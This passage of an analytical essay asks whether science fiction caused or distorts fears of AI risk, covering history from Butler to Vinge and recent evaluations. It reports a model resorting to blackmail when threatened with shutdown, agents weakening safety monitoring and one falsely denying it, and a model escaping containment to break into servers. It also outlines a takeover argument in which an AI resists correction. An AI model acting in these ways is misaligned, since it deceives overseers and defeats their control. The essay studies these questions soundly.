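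This is good evidence that stories can change how a model behaves. It is weaker evidence that stories caused the original problem, because a remedy can work without reversing the cause, as aspirin does for a headache. The most efficient remedy Kutasov and colleagues found was to train the model on conversations in which it advised a *user* facing an ethical dilemma. This training had nothing to do with fictional AIs, and it reduced the rate of misbehaviour to about zero.

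A direct test would be to train Claude without any text about evil AIs and see whether it still resorted to blackmail. *Alignment Pretraining* comes closest so far, with a small model that had seen hardly any discussion of AI. Before post-training, the model still chose the misaligned option in 31% of the scenarios that the artificial documents covered.

*Anthropic's focus on hyperstition*, an essay critical of the company, proposes other causes for the blackmail. ("Hyperstition" is the idea that writing about something helps to make it real.) The model may have imitated stories about human blackmailers, such as an employee afraid of losing his job. The scenario also strongly suggested blackmail, since there was little reason to mention the affair unless somebody was going to use it. Or post-training on difficult tasks may have given the model a weak drive for power. In each case, training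 on many uplifting stories could have overwhelmed the original cause.

A commenter on the essay replied that the experiments at least make Anthropic's explanation plausible, because they show that what a model learns from documents can still affect it after further training. That seems fair, and the experiments should make us more confident that fiction contributed to the blackmail, but they don't show how much it contributed. Silicon Canals (2026), which had reported that science fiction was the proven cause, published a correction in October.

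The test's designers may also be responsible for some of its resemblance to a film. Willison (2026) quotes a member of Anthropic's alignment team who said the exercise was meant to produce results "visceral enough to land with people", so that policymakers would take notice. An affair and a threatened shutdown are visceral, and a screenwriter would choose them too. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes less cinematic failures that researchers have since found, including advanced models sabotaging code, assisting fraud and mislabelling.

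### Developers decide how much the stories matter

The AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2027* describes an AI that deceives its developers, and some people have told the project that publishing such stories could make them come true. The project's *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* replies that post-training shapes a model's values much more than pretraining does, and will matter even more as companies spend more on it. It cites a 2025 Anthropic experiment in which training Claude on documents saying that Claude often cheats at tasks made it cheat more, but even simple post-training aimed at the model's behaviour removed most of the effect.

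The group also points out that one more story is a tiny addition when models learn from almost everything ever written. If stories did turn out to matter, developers could leave them out of the training text or add a million stories about AIs that cooperate with humans.

A story's effect on an AI depends on what developers do with the text. The same film could make one company's model slightly worse, have no effect on a second company's model because the company filtered it out, and make a third company's model easier to correct. Anyone asking whether *The Terminator* has made AI more dangerous also has to consider stories about friendly machines. A model that can learn bad behaviour from Skynet can also learn good behaviour from the Minds in Iain M. Banks's novels, and nobody has measured which influence is stronger.

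Even if fiction did teach Claude to blackmail, this would support only a small part of any film's plot. Learning to act like a villain from a script would not give a model control of any missiles. If films about evil machines raised the chance that an AI escapes human control from 10% to 15% and changed nothing else, the probability of the earlier story of nuclear war and armed resistance would rise only from 0.45% to about 0.7%.

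The blackmail is also no less worrying if the model was only copying a character, just as a man who robs a bank because he saw it done in a film has still robbed it.

### Warnings that prevent what they depict

A frightening story can also lead people to take precautions. If the precautions work, the disaster doesn't happen, and the story looks like a bad prediction.

Suppose there are 200 serious hazards and 800 minor ones. Without precautions, 40% of the serious hazards and 5% of the minor ones end in disaster. Writers are fairly good at recognizing serious hazards, so their stories cover 60% of those and 30% of the minor ones. Each story prompts precautions that halve the chance of disaster.

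| | Serious hazards | Minor hazards | Disasters | Share ending in disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Story written | 120 | 240 | 30 | 8.3% |
| No story | 80 | 560 | 60 | 9.4% |

A third of the hazards in stories are serious, compared with an eighth of the others, so the writers chose well. Yet the hazards they wrote about end in disaster slightly less often than the others, because of the precautions. Without those precautions, 60 of the writers' 360 hazards, or about 17%, would have ended in disaster. Someone who judged the writers by counting disasters would wrongly conclude that they couldn't tell which hazards were serious.

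In this example, the existence of a story is evidence that a hazard will probably cause a disaster if people ignore it, and weak evidence against the claim that the disaster will happen. People often mix up these two claims when they ask whether a story came true. Anyone who counts a failed prediction as a successful warning needs to show that people took precautions because of the story, and that the precautions made a difference. Szilard's secret patent meets the first condition but probably not the second.

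Anthropic's blackmail test comes closer to meeting both. It was fiction, with invented characters and an invented company, and Anthropic meant it as a warning. Anthropic then changed how it trained its models, and Kutasov and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.5 never misbehaves in these tests. They add that this doesn't rule out harmful behaviour in situations they haven't tested.

A warning about AI may alarm developers into preventing what it describes, but it may also end up in the training text and help bring it about. Some of Turner's readers worried that people would use his hypothesis to silence anyone who talks about the risks. He added a note saying that he didn't want pessimists to stop sharing their opinions, and that the problem should be addressed in how AIs are trained.

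One commenter on his essay went further and argued that writing about misaligned AI could have been a mistake only if human text were perfectly safe to train on apart from the passages about misaligned AI. If training on unfiltered human text is safe whatever it contains, the writing did no harm, and if such training is dangerous, developers need to be told. Even if those passages were the only danger, keeping silent would have worked only if nobody had ever published one, and *2001: A Space Odyssey* had already depicted a misaligned AI in 1968.

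## The science-fiction objection to AI risk, and the reverse mistake

In September 2026, a long-running debate among AI researchers about human extinction reached the general public. Jacob Coxon, who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic with a post accusing the leading AI companies of "gambling with our lives". The post drew over 110 million views. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes the online panic as people learned that researchers routinely estimate the odds of human extinction. President Donald Trump called the risks a "hoax", according to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026). The following week, he said that "robots" would not be attacking humans any time soon, according to Raw Story's *Trump scoffs at AI apocalypse warnings and vows to hit the gas* (2026).

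An AI risk claim is a claim that advanced AI could cause severe harm, up to the loss of human control or extinction. People who dismiss such a claim as science fiction may mean that Hollywood invented it, that it sounds like a film, or that it depends on machines that exist only in stories. Refuting one of these objections does not refute the other two.

### Did Hollywood invent the worry?

In *A list of good heuristics that the case for AI x-risk fails* (2019), the AI researcher David Krueger collected eight rules of thumb that might lead a busy machine learning researcher to ignore warnings of an AI takeover. ("X-risk" is short for existential risk.) One is that the idea comes from science fiction, because AI researchers didn't come up with it and "Hollywood did". Krueger doesn't share this objection. The other rules are that only outsiders worry about a takeover, that alarmists about new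 technology have usually been wrong, that nobody can explain how a takeover would happen or test whether it will, and that the idea is too extreme, too far off, and hard to square with the clumsy systems the researcher trains every day.

Krueger thinks rules like these are often accurate. Nobody has time to examine every alarming claim, and people who warn of an AI takeover can look like flat-earthers at first glance. But he adds that researchers shouldn't refuse to listen when someone they respect makes a good case. Using the label "science fiction" this way seems fair. It can help someone decide what to read first, but not predict what they would conclude after reading it. One commenter, who claimed to be one of the more senior AI safety researchers, complained that some of the eight rules were straw men, since Krueger knew perfectly well that experts were worried too.

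Jensen Huang's complaint about people who grew up on science fiction is milder. TechRadar takes him to mean that twentieth-century stories have influenced fears about AI far too much, which could be true even if no story invented those fears.

The worry is older than cinema. In June 1863 Samuel Butler, an Englishman living in New Zealand, published a letter called "Darwin Among the Machines" in a Christchurch newspaper. He had recently read *On the Origin of Species* and noticed that machines were developing much faster than animals or plants ever had. *Past Visions of Artificial Futures* (Taylor and Dorin) quotes his conclusion that we "are ourselves creating our own successors", who would one day be to us what we are to horses and dogs. *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life* (Beard and Torres, 2024) traces the first mention of a catastrophe caused by autonomous machines to this letter. Butler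 himself was fairly relaxed about the prospect and expected the machines to treat us kindly for as long as they needed us to feed and repair them.

Other Victorians applied Darwin's theory to machines. Around 1867 Alfred Marshall, later a famous economist, described to a Cambridge debating club a mechanical brain of wheels and bands that could learn from experience. He said it might also build others like itself, and that natural selection would then favour the ones best suited to their surroundings. Marshall's paper was not published until 1994, and he had probably never seen Butler's letter. In 1879 George Eliot had a narrator explain that such ideas seemed to be "flying around in the air". New factories and a new theory of evolution had apparently given several people the same thought. Their agreement is some evidence that machines were improving quickly, which nobody doubted, but hardly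 evidence that machines would take over.

Butler developed the idea in his novel *Erewhon* (1872), and it then passed back and forth between novelists and scientists. E. M. Forster acknowledged Butler's influence on his own work, which includes a story about people who depend on a worldwide machine. In Karel Čapek's *R.U.R.* (1920), a scientist experiments with robots that can feel pain and irritation, and they come to despise their masters. If the modern worry came from plays like this, we would expect it to be about machines that resent us.

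### What the scientists added

Alan Turing, a founder of computer science, did take the image of a machine takeover from a novel. In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951), he told British radio listeners how a machine might learn from a schoolmaster who pressed one key to signal pleasure and another to signal pain. He then asked them to assume, for the sake of argument, that such machines could think. He said the machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers", since they wouldn't die and could sharpen their wits by talking to each other. At some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control", as in the novel *Erewhon*.

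Krueger (2023), in *Facing AI extinction*, quoted Turing's warning shortly after a White House press secretary laughed at a question about whether AI might kill everyone on Earth. The quotation shows that the idea is respectable, but although Turing gave reasons to think machines would become cleverer than people, he gave none to think they would want to be in charge.

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) defended Samuel Butler's "early predictions" against the common belief that a machine can do only what its maker put into it. He pointed to checkers programs that learned from their own games and, after 10 to 20 hours of practice, could beat the people who had programmed them. He also argued that machines act so fast that we may not understand what one is doing until it is too late to turn it off.

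In Wiener's examples, machines can do harm without resenting anybody. He imagined using war games to train a machine to fight a nuclear war. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country wanted, the machine might win by those rules and sacrifice the nation. He also imagined a factory programmed to make as many bottles as possible, which bankrupts its owner by producing bottles nobody will buy. To explain the problem, he used "The Monkey's Paw", a story in which a man wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation for his son's death.

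Fiction therefore supplied Wiener with illustrations, and perhaps with the idea of a servant who obeys too literally. But his reasoning doesn't depend on magic, and anyone can check it by thinking about the bottle factory. In *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Allan Dafoe and Russell say that Wiener stated the problem clearly and that nobody has solved it. The danger they describe comes from giving an objective to a system more intelligent than the people who specified the objective, and it doesn't require a malevolent consciousness.

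Fiction clearly came first with the idea of a machine that designs better versions of itself. In "The Machine" (1935), John Campbell, the editor who later turned down Vernor Vinge's story about a superhuman mind, wrote about a thinking machine whose makers set it that task. A generation later, *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959), by the British statistician I. J. Good, described the same process and called it an "explosion". Good thought it might lead to a utopia or to "the extermination of the human race", depending on how the machines handled it.

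Good returned to the subject in a better-known paper of 1965. He argued that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed people at every such activity could design still better machines. It would be the last invention we need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell us how to control it. He found it curious that people so seldom made this point outside science fiction, and added (as reproduced in flyingpenguin's *Good 1964*): "It is sometimes worthwhile to take science fiction seriously." Good was recommending stories as a source of ideas. His argument has to be judged on its own merits, and a critic could object that each improvement might be harder to make than the last.

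Vinge took the idea from fiction back to engineers. In *The coming technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) predicted that greater-than-human intelligence would appear within thirty years, mostly because computer hardware had improved so steadily. According to his *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, he presented the paper at a symposium that a NASA research centre co-sponsored. In *Technological Singularity*, a copy of the same paper, he suggests that science fiction writers may have felt the effects of this trend first, because their attempts to extrapolate carefully kept running into "an opaque wall across the future". On this account, the novelists were responding to the hardware, and Vinge's forecast then influenced how technologists thought about it. The forecast was too early, since the thirty years ended in 2023 without greater-than-human intelligence.

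Hollywood did not invent the worry, then, but scientists did have some help from fiction in reaching it. Beard and Torres, who study the history of existential risk research, write that reading speculative fiction when young has strongly influenced many scholars in the field. That makes the number of worried scholars a little less impressive, but it doesn't weaken an argument that anyone can check. The history also can't show that the worry is justified, because eminent people can be wrong and repeating a prediction since 1863 doesn't make it more likely to come true.

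### Does it matter that the claim sounds like a film?

Some critics dismiss AI risk because it sounds like science fiction. According to a blogger's response, *Nathan Robinson’s Primary Argument Against AI Risk*, the left-wing writer Nathan Robinson did so in reply to a socialist who had mentioned the risk. He also likes to call it a "hypothetical computer monster", the blogger reports. The blogger answers that global warming of more than five degrees and nuclear war also sound like science fiction, and that a modern chatbot would have too when the blogger's parents were children.

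These examples show that sounding like science fiction is a poor test of a claim's truth. Almost any large change in technology would sound like science fiction beforehand, including many that happened. Nick Bostrom's correction for good-story bias doesn't make the test reliable, since it only removes the films' influence.

The rest of the blogger's case is less careful. It relies on a survey in which AI researchers gave a 10% chance of a bad outcome and a 5% chance of an extremely bad one, such as human extinction. Later the blogger says experts expect a 10% risk of AI wiping us out, which is twice what the survey supports. Robinson also seems to have argued that we have no reason to think superintelligence will ever exist. This is a better objection than the one about science fiction, and its strength doesn't depend on whether dangerous AI has appeared in films.

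The resemblance can also lead people to respond to a film plot instead of the claim. Lajoie and Sridhar, two AI researchers in Montreal, opened a 2023 essay by calling extinction at the hands of a superintelligent AI "a well-known Hollywood plotline". Hollywood's version usually involves robots, as did Trump's reassurance, but Coxon had warned about AI systems that can improve themselves. The Daily Wire's *Only a few people win from AI hysteria, everyone else loses* (2026) describes an interview in which he said that, before the decade is out, such systems might be powerful enough to seize control of the world. That could be true even if Trump is right that no robot will attack anyone soon.

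People made the same comparison when computers could do very little. In *Will the computer outwit man*, Burck (1964) linked fear of the computer to the sorcerer's apprentice, Frankenstein's monster and the androids of science fiction magazines. He thought computers were making an old fear more real than any earlier invention had. The comparison was as easy to make about the computers of 1964 as it is about the AI of 2026, so it can't tell us much about how dangerous either of them is.

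Some people who worry about AI risk are so keen to avoid the science-fiction label that they deny any likeness to *The Terminator*. A writer on the Effective Altruism Forum called skluug thinks they go too far. In the film, Skynet attacks because its operators try to shut it down, though people making this denial often say the film is about a machine that hates people. Skynet's motive is close to what researchers call instrumental convergence, the idea that an AI with almost any goal would have reason to protect itself and gather resources, since both would help it achieve the goal. The comparison fails for the time machine and the war, in which the humans do implausibly well.

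That is a fair reading of the film. But skluug also suggests that writers produce such stories because the danger is plausible, and writers would need villains even if it weren't. The comparison helps explain the worry but gives no reason to share it.

### Does the claim need things found only in fiction?

The post *Current AI harms are also sci-fi* points out that people who dismiss extinction as science fiction often care about AI's present harms, which science fiction also depicted. In a 1958 story, a machine's drawing wins an art competition, and in 2022 a picture made with Midjourney won a prize at the Colorado State Fair. Asimov wrote about a computer that predicts crimes in "All the Troubles of the World" (1958). A 1953 comic showed robots discriminating against each other by the colour of their casing. The writer concludes that critics apply a standard to extinction that they don't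 apply to anything else.

A commenter replied that people who call extinction science-fictional usually mean that there is no clear sign of it happening soon and no obvious way for it to happen using well-understood science, not that it can't happen because there are stories about it. They think it would first require other things that exist only in stories, such as nanotechnology or "backdoors" into the human mind, and conclude that anyone who finds it imminent has probably been treating fiction as a guide to reality. The commenter wasn't sure that this was a good argument, but said that a list of science fiction's fulfilled predictions does little to weaken it.

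The commenter is right about the list. It would help only if things found solely in science fiction very often became real, and faster-than-light travel, teleportation and antigravity show no sign of doing so. But those examples are not quite comparable to a computer program that outwits people, because each conflicts with known physics or has no basis in it, while nothing in known physics rules out such a program. This version of the objection is about missing mechanisms, so settling it requires looking for them.

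It matters whether the claim needs *all* the missing things or just one of several. Suppose, with invented numbers, that nanotechnology good enough to threaten us and backdoors into the mind each have a 10% chance of ever existing, independently of each other. If an AI needed both in order to take over, the chance that it could get them would be 1%. Now suppose that either would do, and that breaking into computers and paying people to help also has a 50% chance of being enough. The chance that at least one route is open is then

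*1 − 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.595*

or about 60%. A critic who shows that nanotechnology is a fantasy has refuted one story about how an AI might win. To refute the general claim, the critic would have to show that the ordinary routes are closed too.

*Insidious Imaginaries* (Grba, 2025) makes the fullest recent case against this way of thinking. Dejan Grba, an artist and scholar, accepts that science fiction has inspired generations of engineers, but thinks it can provide only metaphors and not "valid foresights", because it is drama made for popular consumption. He mainly objects to the substance of the forecasts. He argues that nobody has a precise definition of intelligence with which to measure a superintelligence, that Bostrom describes in detail how a superintelligent program might take over the world but never explains how it would become superintelligent, and that no one can check forecasts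 of a unique event against past cases. He quotes the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who wrote in 2019 that until we understand intelligence better, such speculations "will remain in the realm of science fiction" and can't be a basis for policy.

Grba is right to ask for the mechanism, and right that a unique event makes any precise probability suspect. His objection that intelligence lacks a definition is weaker, since nobody needed one to discover that a program had beaten its maker at checkers. He also spends many pages on the wealth, politics and misconduct of people who worry about existential risk, which may be a reason to distrust their word but isn't a reason to think that AI is safe. And he finds it plausible that engineers could irreversibly hand critical tasks to powerful systems without equally strong ways to control them, a route to disaster that doesn't depend on science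 fiction.

People can easily mistake a prediction that superintelligence is not coming soon for evidence that it is not dangerous, as an earlier dispute shows. In 2016 the AI researcher Oren Etzioni wrote that few experts believe AI is a threat to humanity. His survey had only asked experts when superintelligence would arrive, and 67.5% had chosen "more than 25 years". Dafoe and the computer scientist Stuart Russell pointed out that Russell had given that answer himself, though he had warned about the risk for years. They wrote that by the same reasoning we should ignore climate change. Etzioni replied that he still disagreed on many details.

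Events can also make this objection out of date. Before July 2026, critics could fairly say that AIs escaped from their makers and broke into other people's computers only in fiction. After an OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face's servers, they could apply the objection only to things that still hadn't happened.

### The claim in four parts

Single-number estimates of the chance of disaster vary enormously. In Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), the highest is 99.99%, from the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy. At the low end, Yann LeCun, who heads AMI Labs, considers disaster much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has said 10 to 25%. These estimates are hard to compare because each combines several questions.

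Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, set out the usual argument step by step. It is difficult to specify exactly what we want an AI to do, so it may end up pursuing something else. Whatever it pursues, it will probably have reason to preserve itself and acquire resources. It may improve itself until it is far cleverer than we are. When we notice the problem and try to correct it, it resists, and by then it is too clever for us to stop. For the whole claim to be true, then, an AI must be capable enough, have aims its developers didn't want, act on them against human oversight, and succeed on a catastrophic scale. (A person could also use AI to make a biological weapon. Swoboda and colleagues treat this as a separate route, since the AI needs no unwanted aims.)

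**Capability.** In June 2026 TechRadar agreed with Huang that current AI was far too primitive, and needed too much human guidance, for us to lose control of it. The claim about guidance looks much weaker after the break-in at Hugging Face the next month, but getting into one company's servers is far short of overpowering everybody who might respond. Axios reported in September that, according to the 2026 International AI Safety Report, today's systems can't cause humanity to lose control. That judgement covers particular systems, and newer ones keep arriving. Nobody had yet reported an AI that redesigned itself repeatedly without human help, as Good imagined, or one that kept itself running for long against determined opposition.

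By the middle of October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehavior by its own agents, which are AIs that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves. These cases show that AI systems do things their developers don't want, but they don't show what the systems were aiming at. An agent may break a rule just to finish the task it was given, which is a different problem from having a goal of its own. The blackmail in Anthropic's tests is also unclear evidence of the model's aims, since the model may partly have been imitating stories.

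Researchers disagree about what a far more capable system would want. Grba sees no reason to believe that a program designed to pursue a fixed goal would adopt domination as its ultimate purpose. In the argument that Swoboda and colleagues describe, however, the program would seek power only as a means to its goal, as a company may seek a monopoly to make money. Mitchell said in a 2024 interview that she didn't believe a superintelligent system would fail to care about our values. Such a system would surely *know* our values, but the dispute is over whether it would act on them. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, looks for weaknesses in the argument, starting with the assumption that superhuman systems would pursue goals at all. The commercial value of systems that pursue goals is one reason to expect them, but nobody has observed an AI that kept an unwanted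 goal of its own for months and across many different tasks.

The evidence that AI systems act against oversight is more direct. In October 2026 OpenAI described two cases in which agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied it. OpenAI said the behaviour could be harmless over-persistence but admitted it had no satisfying explanation. The model that broke into Hugging Face had also escaped the environment meant to contain it. However, further training largely stopped the blackmail in Anthropic's tests, so developers can correct at least some of these tendencies.

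We can infer little from the number 19 about how common such behaviour is, because it leaves out how many tasks the agents completed without trouble, just as a list of science fiction's successes leaves out the failures. It also leaves out anything that OpenAI failed to notice or chose not to publish. The true rate could be tiny, or the worst cases could be missing because the agents concealed them well. By late 2026, nobody had reported an AI that its developers had tried and failed to switch off.

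**Catastrophe.** No AI had caused a catastrophe of this kind by late 2026, so the last part depends entirely on argument. The good record so far is reassuring about the systems we have had, but much less so about more capable ones, because people who fear a takeover never expected the weaker systems to manage it. Wiener's point about speed also applies. If a system acts faster than people can understand it, we may not get a series of gradually worsening accidents to learn from. But this is only a reason to be unsure about the last part. Anyone who assigns it a high probability still needs to explain why people, companies and governments would all fail to contain the system.

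### When an incident looks like a film

Some people make the reverse mistake and treat a film as support for the claim. Coxon told his interviewer that AI was "basically out of science fiction", and he meant it as a reason to worry. After the break-in at Hugging Face, some Associated Press writers thought of Skynet, and the likeness was real, since a computer system had got away from the people in charge of it. The break-in is evidence about AI, but its likeness to The Terminator adds nothing to that evidence. An early scene coming true doesn't make the film's later scenes more probable.

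The four parts make it easier to see how much such an incident should change someone's beliefs. The numbers below are invented, and each credence after the first assumes that the earlier parts are true.

| Part of the claim | Credence before the incident | Credence after it |
|---|---|---|
| An AI is capable enough | 80% | 90% |
| It has unwanted aims | 50% | 60% |
| It acts on them against oversight | 50% | 80% |
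| The result is a catastrophe | 10% | 10% |
| Whole claim | 2% | 4.3% |

The incident more than doubles the probability of the whole claim, so dismissing it would be a mistake. But even someone who became certain of the first three parts would give the whole claim a probability of only 10%. To go higher, they would need evidence about whether people could contain such a system, and a film in which the machines nearly win doesn't provide any.

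Films may still be useful for starting a discussion. Ibrahim, an executive at Google DeepMind, told Fortune (2026) that we should treat apocalyptic science fiction films as cautionary tales, because businesses hadn't talked enough about what could go wrong in earlier waves of technology. She also said the pandemic was a reminder that catastrophic risks aren't always the ones we see coming. That applies to using films as warnings too. An escaped computer gets attention because audiences have seen it before, while a factory that fills its warehouses with unwanted bottles looks like an accounting problem, even though Wiener used it to illustrate the same danger.
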